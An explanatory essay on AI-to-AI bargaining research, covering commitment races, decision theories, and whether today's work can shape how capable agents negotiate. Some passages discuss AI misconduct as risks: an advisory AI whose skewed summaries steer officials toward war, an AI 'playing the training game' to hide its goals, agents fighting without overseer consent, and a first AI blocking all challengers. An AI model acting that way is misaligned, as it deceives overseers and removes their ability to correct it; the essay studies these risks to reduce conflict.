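# Can research today influence how far more capable AI agents will bargain?

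## How AI agents could bargain, and what it would take to influence them

AI safety researchers study bargaining between AI agents using tools mostly from game theory and the study of war. An AI agent is a system that pursues goals by taking actions, often on behalf of a person, a company or a state. When two agents want the same resources, they may reach an agreement, or they may fight and both suffer losses. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research organisation, and elsewhere try to make such fights less likely by influencing how future agents will bargain. Their efforts may not work, because the agents that matter most may be far more capable than any that exist today and may work out for themselves how to bargain, whatever anyone does now.

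Bargaining here means any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, such as litigation, algorithmic trading, or diplomacy between national AI projects. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* follows the economist Thomas Schelling in using the word this broadly. Two AI agents might bargain over shares of computing power, or over the goals of a successor, a later system they build or train to act in their place.

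In that model two agents, Alice and Bob, tell each other what they demand and what they will do if the talks fail. If the demands fit together, they split the resource. If they don't, as when Alice insists on 50% and Bob on 70%, each falls back on its alternative, which may be to walk away or to attack. Much of the outcome depends on what happened before the talks, because each agent arrives with a bargaining policy, a rule for deciding what to demand, what to concede and how to answer threats. Anyone who wants to change the outcome has to change those policies or how agents come to adopt them.

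### Why capable agents might fail to agree

Clever agents might never fight. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of two countries that dispute a territory worth *d* to each. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and each side loses *c* by fighting. The first country can therefore expect *pd* − *c* from war, and the second (1 − *p*)*d* − *c*. These add up to *d* − 2*c*, which is less than the territory is worth, so some division must be better for both than war. If *d* is 100, *p* is 0.6 and *c* is 10, war is worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second, and any division that gives the first between 50 and 70 leaves both better off. Even if they can't divide the territory, they could let a simulation that both trust pick the winner, and avoid the losses of war.

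In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states still go to war. Clifton later adapted Fearon's answers to artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with broadly human abilities or better) in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*

One answer is private information. Suppose the first country has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 0.9, while the second still believes that chance is 0.6. The first will now accept no less than 80 and the second no less than 30, which adds up to more than the 100 available. Announcing the weapon would convince nobody, since a country without one would make the same claim, and demonstrating it might teach the enemy how to counter it. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same reasoning to conflict between AI and people. It argues that such failures to reach a deal are especially likely there, partly because people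 find it hard to measure what an AI system can do or to interpret how it works.

Agents who know everything relevant about each other can still be unable to make a credible commitment, which means binding their future behaviour in a way that others have good reason to believe. If one country will soon be much stronger, it may sincerely promise not to exploit its strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise later, so its rival has a reason to attack now. A lottery over an indivisible holy site has the same problem, because the loser has no reason to respect the result after the draw.

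Agents with more power to commit can still fail to reach a deal, because their commitments can clash. Game theorists illustrate this with Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. In Clifton's version, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1, while each loses 10 if they crash. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, provided that the other still has one. If both throw theirs out at the same moment, they crash because both commitments are perfectly credible. An agent that binds itself to accept no less than 60% of a resource takes the same risk. The advantage of committing first can also set off a commitment race.

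Two agents may also both want a fair split but disagree about what is fair. Suppose they have 60 hours of computing time to divide, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. One can use all 60 hours and the other at most 30. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula, maximises the product of the two agents' gains and gives each 30 hours. A rival formula, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each the same fraction of the most it could have used, so the first gets 40 hours and the second 20. If each agent holds out for the formula that favours it, they demand 70 hours between them. Clifton's 2020 agenda describes a scheme in which agents commit to carry out threats only against a counterpart that refuses a fair split. Clifton concedes that the scheme is brittle because it fails if the agents use different bargaining solutions.

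### What AI agents could do that people cannot

People can sign contracts and stake their reputations, but they can't let others inspect their minds. Clifton suggests that AI agents could do this by giving their counterparts copies of themselves to study until the counterparts are satisfied about which commitments are in force. To ensure that a treaty is kept, the agents could also jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry it out.

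Agents could also commit conditionally, so that what one does depends on what the other has committed to. In a simple case from the Center on Long-Term Risk's model, Alice adopts a program that demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights over any disagreement. Even this simple program responds to Bob's, unlike a flat demand for 60%.

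The formal study of such rules goes back to the program games of the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. The setting is usually the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If both players submit a program that cooperates only with an identical program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching programs because the other's program would then defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that this is fragile because agents from different developers are unlikely to share every line of code. They describe a more robust program that cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does.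 Without the 1% chance of cooperating outright, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

Conditional promises can also help when agents have private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by Di Giovanni and Clifton, studies agents that reveal private information only if the other side commits to something, such as not using it against them. According to Clifton's summary of the result, agents that can both disclose and commit in this way always have an efficient equilibrium available. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy, and no other outcome would make one agent better off without making another worse off.

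Agents may not find such an equilibrium even when one exists. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that there are often many equilibria, and that each agent may pick one slightly better for itself, with a poor result for all. Clifton adds reasons why the new abilities may come too late or fall short. Early systems might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can redesign themselves or read each other's workings. A system that can make itself transparent may delay doing so for fear of falling behind a rival. And the only way to learn how willing a very complex agent is to fight may be to run simulations of it that take a lot of computing power. Even if all this went well, agents could still make incompatible commitments, because they sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. They could reduce the danger with a fallback, such as a promise to bargain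 again if their first commitments clash. One such fallback is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off.

An agent can also start by committing only partially. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, partial commitments include delegating the agent's remaining choices to a successor and resolving to follow a particular decision theory.

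### Deciding against an exact copy

A decision theory is an account of which option is rational given an agent's beliefs and goals. The term also refers to the rule an agent actually follows. The main theories agree in most everyday cases but differ when one agent's choice is evidence about another's. People rarely face an extreme case of this, but Conitzer and Oesterheld observe that software does, because it is routinely copied and different people may well have copies of the same agent act for them.

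Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Both choose at the same time and cannot communicate. The payoffs below, with the agent's own first, come from *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a research note on how training affects a language model's reasoning.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | +1, +1 | −1, +2 |
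| **Agent defects** | +2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an option only by what choosing it causes. The agent's choice has no effect on what happens in the other room, so the agent treats the probability that the copy cooperates as fixed at some value *q*. Cooperating is then worth *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, and defecting is worth 2*q*, which is one point more whatever *q* is. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and get 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the rationale that a good decision aims at a good outcome, not just at evidence of one.

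Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an option by the outcome the agent would expect if it learned that it had chosen that option. If it learned that it had cooperated, it would conclude that its copy almost certainly had too, and would expect +1. If it learned that it had defected, it would expect 0. An EDT agent therefore cooperates.

Logical decision theories (LDT) are a newer family of theories that includes functional and updateless decision theory. They judge a choice as the output of a procedure that others may also run or predict. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the agent reasons that it and its twin are going through the same train of thought, so it only has to decide how that train of thought should end. Both get +1 if it ends in cooperation and 0 if it ends in defection, so the LDT agent cooperates.

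EDT and LDT agree here for different reasons, and a case with no copy in it separates them. Imagine that smoking is harmless, but that a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. On the standard version of EDT an agent should refrain, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. An LDT agent that enjoys smoking smokes, as a CDT agent does, since a lesion neither runs nor predicts anyone's reasoning. (Some versions of EDT escape this verdict, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge.)

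An LDT agent can also have reason to cooperate with an imperfect copy of itself. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment (2020)* considers two agents whose decisions match 80% of the time. With the payoffs above, cooperation is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and defection is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Cooperation is the better choice whenever the match rate is above 75%. Against an opponent that does not share its decision procedure, such as a CDT agent, the LDT agent defects.

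Philosophers have argued over CDT and EDT since 1969 without settling the dispute. Defenders of CDT say that the agent can't affect its copy's choice, so cooperating just loses it a point. LDT also has a technical gap. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs (2023)* notes that it seems to require a formal theory of how one logical fact can depend on another. The dispute matters for bargaining because threats also depend on prediction. A CDT agent that already faces a believable threat gives in if refusing would be worse for it. An LDT agent also considers that the threatener may have made the threat only because it predicted the agent would give in. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that LDT agents resist extortion.

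### Four questions about influence

Work on AI bargaining is tractable if effort put into it can do some good. That depends on whether present work reaches the systems that matter, whether its effect lasts, whether the outcome would have been as good without it, and whether the effect is in the right direction.

A developer might train today's models to prefer conditional commitments to flat demands. The systems that matter are those powerful enough that a conflict between them would be catastrophic. If another company builds those systems using other methods and without consulting this work, the training will have improved only models that are no longer in use. Even if the preference reaches a powerful system, later training may erase it, or the system may examine and discard it before any serious dispute arises.

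A developer's special training could have a lasting effect on how an AI bargains and still be unnecessary, because the AI would have avoided conflict without it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* focuses mostly on this possibility and gives two ways it could happen. Systems capable enough to wage a damaging conflict might also be capable enough to avoid it. Or intent alignment, the property of an AI that tries to do what its human principals want, might be enough to prevent conflicts that those principals would reject.

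A separate worry is that influencing how agents bargain could make outcomes worse. Clifton warns that agents whose commitments are more credible may commit to carrying out threats more often, which could increase total losses from conflict. The 2020 agenda raises a similar concern about the research itself, citing the argument that naive use of formal models of rationality did harm in Cold War strategy.

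One "no" is enough to eliminate the benefit, because the expected benefit is a product, *r* × *s* × Δ, where *r* is the probability that the work reaches the systems that matter, *s* is the probability that its effect then lasts, and Δ is how much better the outcome is with the effect than without it. The product is zero if the work cannot reach those systems, if its effect cannot last, or if things would have gone as well without it. If the work pushes the wrong way, Δ is negative, and the more likely the work is to reach those systems and have a lasting effect, the greater the expected harm.

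Few people would answer any of the four questions with a simple yes or no, and the Center on Long-Term Risk expects disagreements to be about likelihood and scale. If research has a one-in-five chance of influencing the right systems, and that influence has a one-in-five chance of lasting, the expected benefit is one twenty-fifth of the benefit hoped for. That might still justify the effort if the conflicts at stake are bad enough, but only for someone who has reason to think Δ is positive.

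## The case that more capable systems will choose their own bargaining policies

Many people who doubt that bargaining research can help expect the important disputes to involve superintelligences, AI systems that far surpass people at almost every intellectual task. They give three reasons for doubt. One is that a superintelligence will understand bargaining better than its makers did and will correct their mistakes. Another is that developers will retrain and redesign their systems so often that today's influence will disappear, whether or not the final systems bargain well. The third is that an intent-aligned AI will bargain as its principals would want, so solving alignment would also deal with conflict.

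In the product *r* × *s* × Δ, the claim about retraining implies that *s* is close to zero, and the claims about self-repair and alignment imply that Δ is. Self-repair and alignment would be good news, but retraining might not be. A company that accidentally trains away a good disposition may end up with a system that bargains badly, so a sceptic who thinks retraining makes the work futile still has reason to worry about conflict.

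### Does a superintelligence need human bargaining theory?

In *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, Dawn Drescher asked why so few people work on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a vast scale. She argued that preventing conflict between AIs is more tractable than aligning them with human values. Human values are a tiny target, and AIs with other values have no reason to help anyone hit it. But any fairly rational AI would willingly adopt a good method of avoiding destructive fights, because it loses by fighting. People might only have to put such methods into the public text on which developers train their models. They could also add some Schelling points, which are options that agents settle on because each expects the others to.

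In a LessWrong exchange with Dawn Drescher, Garrett Baker replied that a superintelligence "won't need humans to tell it the best bargaining math it can use" (*All of Dawn Drescher's Comments + Replies*). People could improve on what it would find alone only by outdoing it at a task it has strong incentives to master. Baker also asked why two AIs would ever start a war that both expected to last forever.

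Baker argues against Drescher from her own premise. If every rational AI wants a good way to bargain, each will look for one. It will be able to read everything that game theorists have written and then think about the problem far more than they did. People have already suggested that two AIs on the brink of war could fight over 1% of what they dispute and let the result settle the rest. A superintelligence could presumably come up with that idea too, and with better ones.

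Eli Tyre raised a similar puzzle about why early AI safety researchers worked on decision theory. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it important to solve decision theory before anyone built a powerful AI. Wei Dai, who has written about the subject since those early discussions, recalled the fear that an AI with the wrong theory might give in to threats, stumble into commitment races or fail to cooperate with other AIs. Yet the institute also expected the first such system to be a "seed AI", which would begin with many flawed components, test each one and replace it with something better. Tyre asked why it wouldn't do the same with its decision theory. If the researchers could see how a bad theory makes an agent exploitable, the seed AI could see it too and adopt the best remedy it could find, perhaps long before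 anyone tried to extort it.

Drescher answered Baker that people should stop treating superintelligences as ideal reasoners. She thought that a decade earlier, assuming perfect play had been the only way to work out anything definite about them. By the time of the exchange, they seemed likely to be more advanced successors of GPT-4, which might apply some bargaining solutions without reflection, simply because training had rewarded doing so. She expected such systems to be about as flawed as the US National Security Agency or Department of Defense, though in different ways. An AI might misjudge its opponent or make a mistake while readying its weapons.

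Drescher thought that anyone who wants to leave bargaining to the AIs must first make sure the AIs think about how they bargain. Training them in settings that reward looking for gains from trade more than looking for exploits might help. If that proves unreliable, developers could pick a bargaining solution and train enough AIs to use it that it becomes a Schelling point for later ones. Drescher wasn't sure how many would be enough, and wondered whether it would take more than a third of AIs or only those from particularly prominent projects. She thought the opportunity would end once the leading companies had settled the training data for the systems that will matter most.

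Drescher was right about where the next systems would come from, since the leading AI agents of 2026 are still built around large language models. The first systems able to wage a serious conflict will therefore probably have habits left over from training. Baker could accept this and still expect a superintelligence to discard those habits after examining them. Much depends, then, on whether the first catastrophic dispute comes before or after that examination.

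Better theory might not settle a dispute even between agents that had both reflected at length. Two agents can understand every bargaining solution perfectly and still insist on different ones, as in the earlier dispute over 60 hours of computing time, so there may be no single "best bargaining math". A superintelligence would see the risk of such a disagreement and might prepare a fallback, but its counterpart would need a compatible one.

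A superintelligence also doesn't have to be a single agent with one set of interests. States sometimes go to war because the people who choose war keep most of the gains while others suffer the losses. An AI made up of many subsystems could have the same problem, and knowing more game theory wouldn't by itself change which subsystem decides.

Tyre's question also assumes that the seed AI would recognise its decision theory as flawed. An agent that loses money through an arithmetic error has good reason to correct it, but an agent that chooses by a particular decision theory may also use that theory to judge proposed replacements. Yudkowsky expects a causal decision theorist to turn itself into a different agent, Son-of-CDT, rather than a follower of LDT.

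### A first AI with no rivals

An exploitable AI may come to no harm if nobody is in a position to exploit it. Michael Cohen argued along these lines in a 2018 Facebook discussion with Yudkowsky. Cohen thought an aligned superintelligence following CDT had a better than 99% chance of bringing about an "existential win", roughly a secure future for humanity. Yudkowsky replied that LDT agents could exploit such a system and whatever it turned itself into. Cohen disputed this, but also offered an argument meant to work even if Yudkowsky was right.

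Cohen expected that if the first artificial general intelligence had no limits on what it could think about or how it could modify itself, it would gain a decisive advantage and prevent anyone from ever building a serious challenger. Its decision theory might be exploitable in principle, but it would never meet an agent able to exploit it. If its developers kept it limited, Cohen said, the result would count as a win only if the system could still prevent challengers, since otherwise a later AI might undo everything. Once developers know how to build a limited system that can prevent challengers, they gain nothing more by giving it a better decision theory. Cohen admitted that relying on this argument would concede a good deal about exploitability.

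Drescher agreed with part of this. She pointed out that a conflict needs at least two sides and people are too weak and badly coordinated to be much of an opponent, so a takeover by a single AI worried her less. But in *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* she guessed there was perhaps a 90% chance that several powerful AIs would emerge together. She based this on the rather slow progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and said she would revise it if the pace changed. In 2026 several companies have systems of broadly similar ability, which fits her guess. One of them could still pull far ahead if its AI sped up its own development.

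Even a company that pulled ahead might have to bargain while its AI was gaining a decisive advantage, with governments, competitors and weaker AIs that saw this coming and had a reason to attack early. Drescher thought that a single uncooperative AI could ruin coordination among the rest even if it had just 1% of their power. Cohen's argument concerns an AI that already has a decisive advantage. It gives a good reason to neglect bargaining if one system is likely to get so far ahead, so quickly, that nobody can contest its rise. If there is a 90% chance of several powerful AIs, the argument doesn't address most of the risk.

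### What retraining could erase

The claim that later training will erase the effects of present work depends only on developers continuing to build AI systems for other purposes. It doesn't require a superintelligence to examine its own habits, or anyone to find a better theory of bargaining.

A company that has trained one model to prefer conditional commitments may train the next from fresh weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the new model inherits nothing directly. The company may then reward that model for winning negotiations on behalf of customers, which could teach it to make flat demands. A few years later, engineers may switch to another architecture or let AI systems design their own successors. The preference for conditional commitments could disappear during any of these changes if nobody tries to preserve it, even if nobody objects to it.

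A bargaining disposition can be likely to survive each replacement of one AI system by the next, yet unlikely to survive several. If, for illustration, each new system has a 70% chance of keeping the disposition, and there are five replacements before the first dangerous conflict, the chance that it survives is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. With an even chance at each step, it is about 3%.

The calculation assumes that each system can get the disposition only from the one before it. Developers can also reinstill it in each new model by reusing the same training data, or refuse to release a model that fails a test of how it bargains. Public text, the route Drescher had in mind, can reach every company that trains on it. Both routes depend on a lasting practice or body of writing, so the loss of one model's weights matters less. Companies may still abandon the practice if it makes their agents less profitable.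 Experiments can show how well a disposition in a single model survives further training, but not whether companies will keep instilling it.

### Is intent alignment enough?

The third claim is appealing because people who have safe and very capable AIs can simply ask them to solve the bargaining problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), by Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, examines how far this reasoning holds.

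The three accept much of the sceptic's case. If an AI learns a preference for conflict from its training data against its developers' wishes, that is misalignment, and finding and removing the preference is alignment research. An aligned AI should also check what its overseers want before it does anything irreversible, especially before it starts a war.

They then look for ways in which intent-aligned AIs could still end up in unendorsed conflict, meaning conflict that the human principal, on reflection, would not have endorsed when deploying the AI. (If people knowingly order their AIs to fight, the problem lies with the people, and a better-designed AI may not solve it.) Unendorsed conflict requires two failures together. First, an AI must either lack an ability it needs to avoid conflict or misunderstand what its principal wants from the bargaining. It might misjudge how bad the principal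 would consider a particular war, or how the principal would want to think through a difficult bargaining problem. Second, consultation with the overseer must fail to prevent the conflict.

Agents might lack the necessary abilities because developers locked in an architecture that can't solve the problems of private information and commitment. For example, two companies in a race might both refuse a six-month delay that would make their agents easier for others to inspect. If the agents later got into a dispute, neither could prove that it would keep a promise of restraint. Consulting their overseers wouldn't help, because the overseers couldn't prove it either.

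Much of this already holds for the agents of 2026. A typical one is a language model that a company has trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, and connected to software tools. The company can't reliably read the model's intentions from its weights, and it has commercial reasons to keep those weights from its rivals. Such an agent can't offer a counterpart anything like the short, readable programs of program games. Sometimes it can use other arrangements instead. Drescher mentions escrow, which lets people who don't trust each other trade by having a third party hold the goods until both sides have delivered. But escrow needs a third party that both sides accept and neither can rob, which may be hard to find when the two sides are rival states or the most powerful AIs in the world.

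It is less clear that today's designs will be locked in. Companies often change their models and the software around them, and could add better means of commitment if customers or governments asked for them. A redesign would help only if it came before the first serious dispute. Of the three scenarios the Center on Long-Term Risk emphasises, this one seems the most likely, because today's systems already lack the necessary abilities.

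AIs might also corrupt human preferences without meaning to. An AI might advise a government through months of negotiations, summarising the rival's behaviour, drafting the options and explaining the risks. If its summaries make the rival look slightly more hostile than it is, the officials may gradually come to favour an ultimatum. When the AI asks whether it should issue one, they say yes. It has consulted its overseers and followed their instructions, but its summaries have changed their judgement since they deployed it. This is why the Center on Long-Term Risk defines unendorsed conflict by what the principal would have endorsed at deployment, so that approval given just before a war isn't enough to make the war endorsed.

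Developers in 2026 still train their models partly on human judgements of their answers. People who know little about commitment races may reward advice that sounds firm, and a model that learns from them can pass the same mistake on to others. AI advice seems quite likely to distort some people's judgement in this way. Whether this could cause a catastrophic conflict depends on how much leaders rely on such advice and whether they also listen to people who disagree with it.

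A sceptic can reply that an AI which corrupts its principals' preferences isn't really aligned. That depends partly on what "alignment" means. If it includes protecting people's judgement during negotiations, alignment may well be enough, but someone still has to find out how to protect that judgement. The sceptic's conclusion follows only if alignment work done without considering bargaining would solve that problem.

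The remaining scenario is a catastrophe that leaves no overseer able to correct an AI's mistakes. For example, an AI might wrongly believe that its principals would rather fight than give up a certain territory. Normally they would correct it, but if an attack has killed them or cut them off, the AI may go on fighting for territory they would have conceded.

This seems the least likely of the three with today's agents. They run in data centres that depend on electricity, repairs and staff, so a disaster large enough to remove every overseer would probably stop the agents too. Military systems designed to keep working after an attack would be more dangerous, and so would future agents that could maintain their own hardware.

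Overseers who are alive but too slow are much easier to imagine. Companies already let agents carry out long series of actions without approving each one. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AIs aligned with different people will inherit those people's conflicts and act on them far too fast for any existing human process to resolve. The argument about speed is serious, because an agent that needs a person to approve every move is at a disadvantage against a rival that doesn't wait. But the essay goes too far when it claims that no AI could settle such conflicts because people would accept only a democratic process run by humans. People with opposed interests often accept a deal that their lawyers have negotiated, and fast agents can exchange offers as quickly as threats.

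Even if alignment isn't enough, it might be sensible to wait, because aligned AI assistants could probably do research on conflict much faster than people can today. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni accept this point and recommend more work on how to use such assistants to reduce conflict, and less on questions the assistants could answer later. One product of that work would be a manual for overseers on how to train AIs to avoid failures of cooperation. They also accept that alignment research may still be the better way to reduce conflict, and ask only that some AI safety work address conflict directly.

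### If alignment fails

Developers may also fail to align their systems at all, in which case nobody can rely on alignment to prevent conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that research today might still help, because a simple change in how developers train an AI could make it less inclined to harm others, whatever other goals it develops.

In its example, two AI systems guard vaults and report to human overseers. The overseers train both systems in a shared environment and keep whichever earns more reward. Suppose one action earns each system 3 points, while another earns the acting system 1 point and takes 4 from the other. The first action leaves them level, but the second puts the acting system 5 points ahead, so selection favours the system that harms its competitor. Over many rounds, that system may come to value the harm for its own sake. If the overseers instead judge each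 system only by its own score, the harmless action does better because it earns 3 points rather than 1.

The overseers don't need to know exactly what goals the systems are forming. Someone watching human evolution could hardly have predicted everything people would come to care about, but might have predicted that they would sometimes want to help or harm one another. Removing a reward for harming others is also a much coarser change than teaching careful reasoning about commitments, and the authors think coarse changes are more likely to work on a misaligned system.

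The argument depends on two conditions. First, the AI must form its goals before it starts "playing the training game", which means behaving well in order to do well in training while pursuing some other goal. After that point, its behaviour may reveal little about what it wants. Second, its spite must extend beyond the counterparts it met in training, or removing it will make little difference to later disputes. The paper suggests that spite is more likely to extend this far if an AI trains in several environments that reward it, because "work out what the other wants and prevent it" is simpler to learn than a separate grudge for each. The case is theoretical, and the paper acknowledges that steering a misaligned AI's behaviour in conflict in any particular direction seems difficult.

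### What the sceptic still has to show

A sceptic can't show that superintelligences will repair their own bargaining just by pointing out that they will be clever. The AIs must recognise a harmful policy as harmful by their own standards before they fight or make a commitment they can't take back, such as binding themselves to a reckless demand. Their counterparts must also arrive at compatible policies.

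Retraining would make today's research futile only if it blocked every route by which that research could reach later systems, including training data and release tests as well as the weights of any one model. It would also have to do so before an AI makes its first major commitments. A disposition that lasts only until then could still determine what those commitments are, and the AI might be bound by them long after the disposition had gone.

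## The case that early commitments and design choices bind later systems

An AI may make its first major commitments before anyone, including the AI itself, understands bargaining well enough to make them wisely. If those commitments hold, a wiser successor inherits them even if it would not have made them. It may then be too late for a superintelligence to correct some of its makers' mistakes, although sceptics expect it to do so. Design choices can also bind an AI. A company that builds an AI to reject any offer of less than half of what is being divided has bound it, even if the AI never makes a commitment.

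### How a commitment race starts

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, explains why agents might commit too early. He considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences, regardless of how their options arose. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse for it, even if the other side created the situation on purpose. Kokotajlo calls these agents "cowards" for that reason, and "bullies" because they will threaten anyone they expect to yield without retaliating.

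Suppose Alice and Bob are bargaining, and if either learns that the other has committed to a high demand, they will accept what is left. Bob's best protection is to commit first to refusing such demands, and Alice's best answer is to commit even earlier.

Which agent moves "first" depends on what each agent knew when it chose, not on when it chose. If Bob commits on Monday and Alice commits on Tuesday without having heard about or guessed his commitment, it can't have influenced hers. If Bob gives way on Monday because he predicts that Alice will commit on Tuesday, Alice has in effect moved first.

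Thinking longer can weaken an agent's position. Alice might learn of Bob's commitment from a message or by reasoning about him. Once she expects him to insist on 60%, her best response is to settle for 40%. If Bob foresees that she will reason this way and give in, he has a reason to insist on 60%. She would have done better to commit before thinking about him. Such agents would all gain if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing while it still knows little.

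In Kokotajlo's example of how early commitments could lead to conflict, two AGIs think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily, meaning only to protect themselves. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

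Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent could make such a crude commitment. It will weigh the benefit of more thought against the benefit of moving first, and the second will make it commit sooner than it otherwise should. The commitment will then depend on how wise the agent is at that moment, however wise it later becomes. It is also unclear whether greater intelligence on both sides helps, because two cleverer agents are better at finding a fair settlement, but each is also better at finding ways to get slightly more than its share.

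People seldom make devastating threats, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AIs might make them more often. An AI could bind itself by altering its own code, and others might find its commitments easier to believe. By contrast, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten, as a toddler, to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she had no way to bind herself to do it. Some AIs may also be harder to retaliate against than any person. Concern for reputation prevents a lot of everyday bullying, but it matters less when a single threat can decide everything. Kokotajlo describes his claims as strong but weakly held, and isn't certain that the problem is big.

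### Two successors that each demand 60%

A simple example shows how haste makes a clash more likely. Two AIs are each building a successor, and the successors will later divide a resource. Either AI can bind its successor to demand 60%. If it learns in time that the other has already done so, it leaves its own successor free to accept 40%. But each AI needs a time *d* to receive news of the other's commitment and check that it is real. If both AIs bind their successors before they have confirmed the other's commitment, the successors demand 120% between them and fight.

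Suppose two AIs each commit at a random moment in a period of length *T*, and news of a commitment takes time *d* to reach the other AI. The chance that they clash because neither sees the other's commitment in time is 1 − (1 − *d*/*T*)². (If the two AIs' timings are plotted along the sides of a square, the cases in which they commit more than *d* apart form two triangles, which together cover (1 − *d*/*T*)² of the square.) If the news takes one day and the period is ten days, the chance of a clash is 19%. If both AIs hurry and commit within two days, the chance is 75%, although the news still takes one day.

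Real agents would choose whether and when to commit. Suppose each of two agents gets 60 if it alone commits, 40 if only the other commits, 50 if neither does and nothing if both do. An agent that believes there is a probability *q* that the other has made a commitment it can't see expects 60(1 − *q*) from committing and 50(1 − *q*) + 40*q* from holding back. Committing is better whenever *q* is below one fifth. If both put *q* at 15%, each expects 51 from committing and 48.5 from holding back, so both commit and get nothing, even though neither reasoned badly from its mistaken belief about the other. Clifton argues more generally that uncertainty about others' commitments can make it optimal for each agent to insist on a narrow range of demands, which then turn out to be incompatible.

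The illustration leaves out smaller demands, warnings, and any chance to bargain again after a clash. It also assumes that an AI can prove it has bound its successor. Without that proof, the other side has little reason to give way, so committing first gains little. A race to commit first between agents like today's would need better verification, or a cruder substitute such as published rules that outsiders can audit.

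### Why early systems may commit too soon

The danger may be greatest early in an AI takeoff, the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Clifton thinks an AI is most likely to delay making itself transparent at this early stage, for fear of falling behind. Suppose it needs three months to design a successor that others can inspect. If a rival could become twice as strong in that time, the AI may instead build an opaque successor with a fixed minimum demand. That successor may come to understand bargaining far better than its maker did, but it starts with a demand it didn't choose and no way to show others what it intends.

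An early AI that can start a destructive conflict may still be unable to examine its own reasoning well enough to foresee the consequences of its commitments. Clifton suggests that at that stage it may be little better than people at solving problems of information and commitment.

An AI can behave as if it had made a commitment even when nobody chose one. Clifton describes an unforgiving agent, which would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept a settlement it dislikes. If two such agents prefer different settlements, they will act like agents with incompatible commitments. Clifton thinks preferences this extreme are unlikely, but milder ones still narrow the range of deals an agent will accept. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Torges, 2021) suggests that an AI might learn to refuse low offers in training, either because refusing was an advantage in an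 environment that works like evolution or because the AI imitates people who refuse them.

Clifton therefore thinks researchers could help without solving every hard problem in bargaining theory. They could give early aligned AIs a good enough starting point that the AIs' own deliberation leads to good bargaining rather than a catastrophic commitment. This help only has to reach the systems that make the first binding choices.

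### Should developers leave the problem to their AIs?

Torges thinks developers can't safely leave the problem to more capable successors. One reason is that development may already have fixed their beliefs or standards of fairness. Another is that any method of choosing between standards favours somebody, which leads to what Torges calls "incompatibility problems all the way down". If Alice gains from the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and Bob from the Nash solution, they have to bargain over which to use. If they look for a rule to settle that, they have to bargain over the rule.

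Beliefs can be incompatible too. Two AIs may start with different estimates of how often threats are bluffs, perhaps only because training began from different random weights or used different opponents. One might then escalate because it wrongly thinks the other is bluffing. More intelligence may not remove this difference, since many starting estimates are reasonable and agents see too little of each other's behaviour to correct them. Torges argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev might have failed to resolve the Cuban Missile Crisis.

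Torges expects such mismatches mainly between systems that different developers have trained separately, and compares these systems to people from different cultures. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Torges cites experiments in which the average offer among Western university students was usually 42–48%, while average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. There is also some evidence that people cooperate less well across cultures, but Torges considers it weak because distrust of strangers could explain the effect.

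The regress shows that intelligence alone doesn't ensure agreement, but it doesn't show that agreement is unlikely. People facing the same problem often stop the regress by splitting the difference or tossing a coin, and two AIs that both badly want to avoid a fight could do the same. Torges allows that many advanced systems may be reasonable enough to agree on principles that each can accept, but argues that nothing guarantees that development will produce such systems.

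Torges thinks developers are better placed to agree than their AI successors because they know less. In the earlier dispute over 60 hours of computing time, the Nash solution split the hours evenly, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution shifted ten hours to the agent that could use more. Two companies that don't know whose AI will be able to use more can expect 30 hours on average under either rule, so they have no reason to fight over which to adopt. Once the AIs know which of them can use more, the choice of rule makes a ten-hour difference to each. The companies are also likely to fear a catastrophe more than they want a larger share of a huge future resource, and Torges expects AIs to be less prone to this bias.

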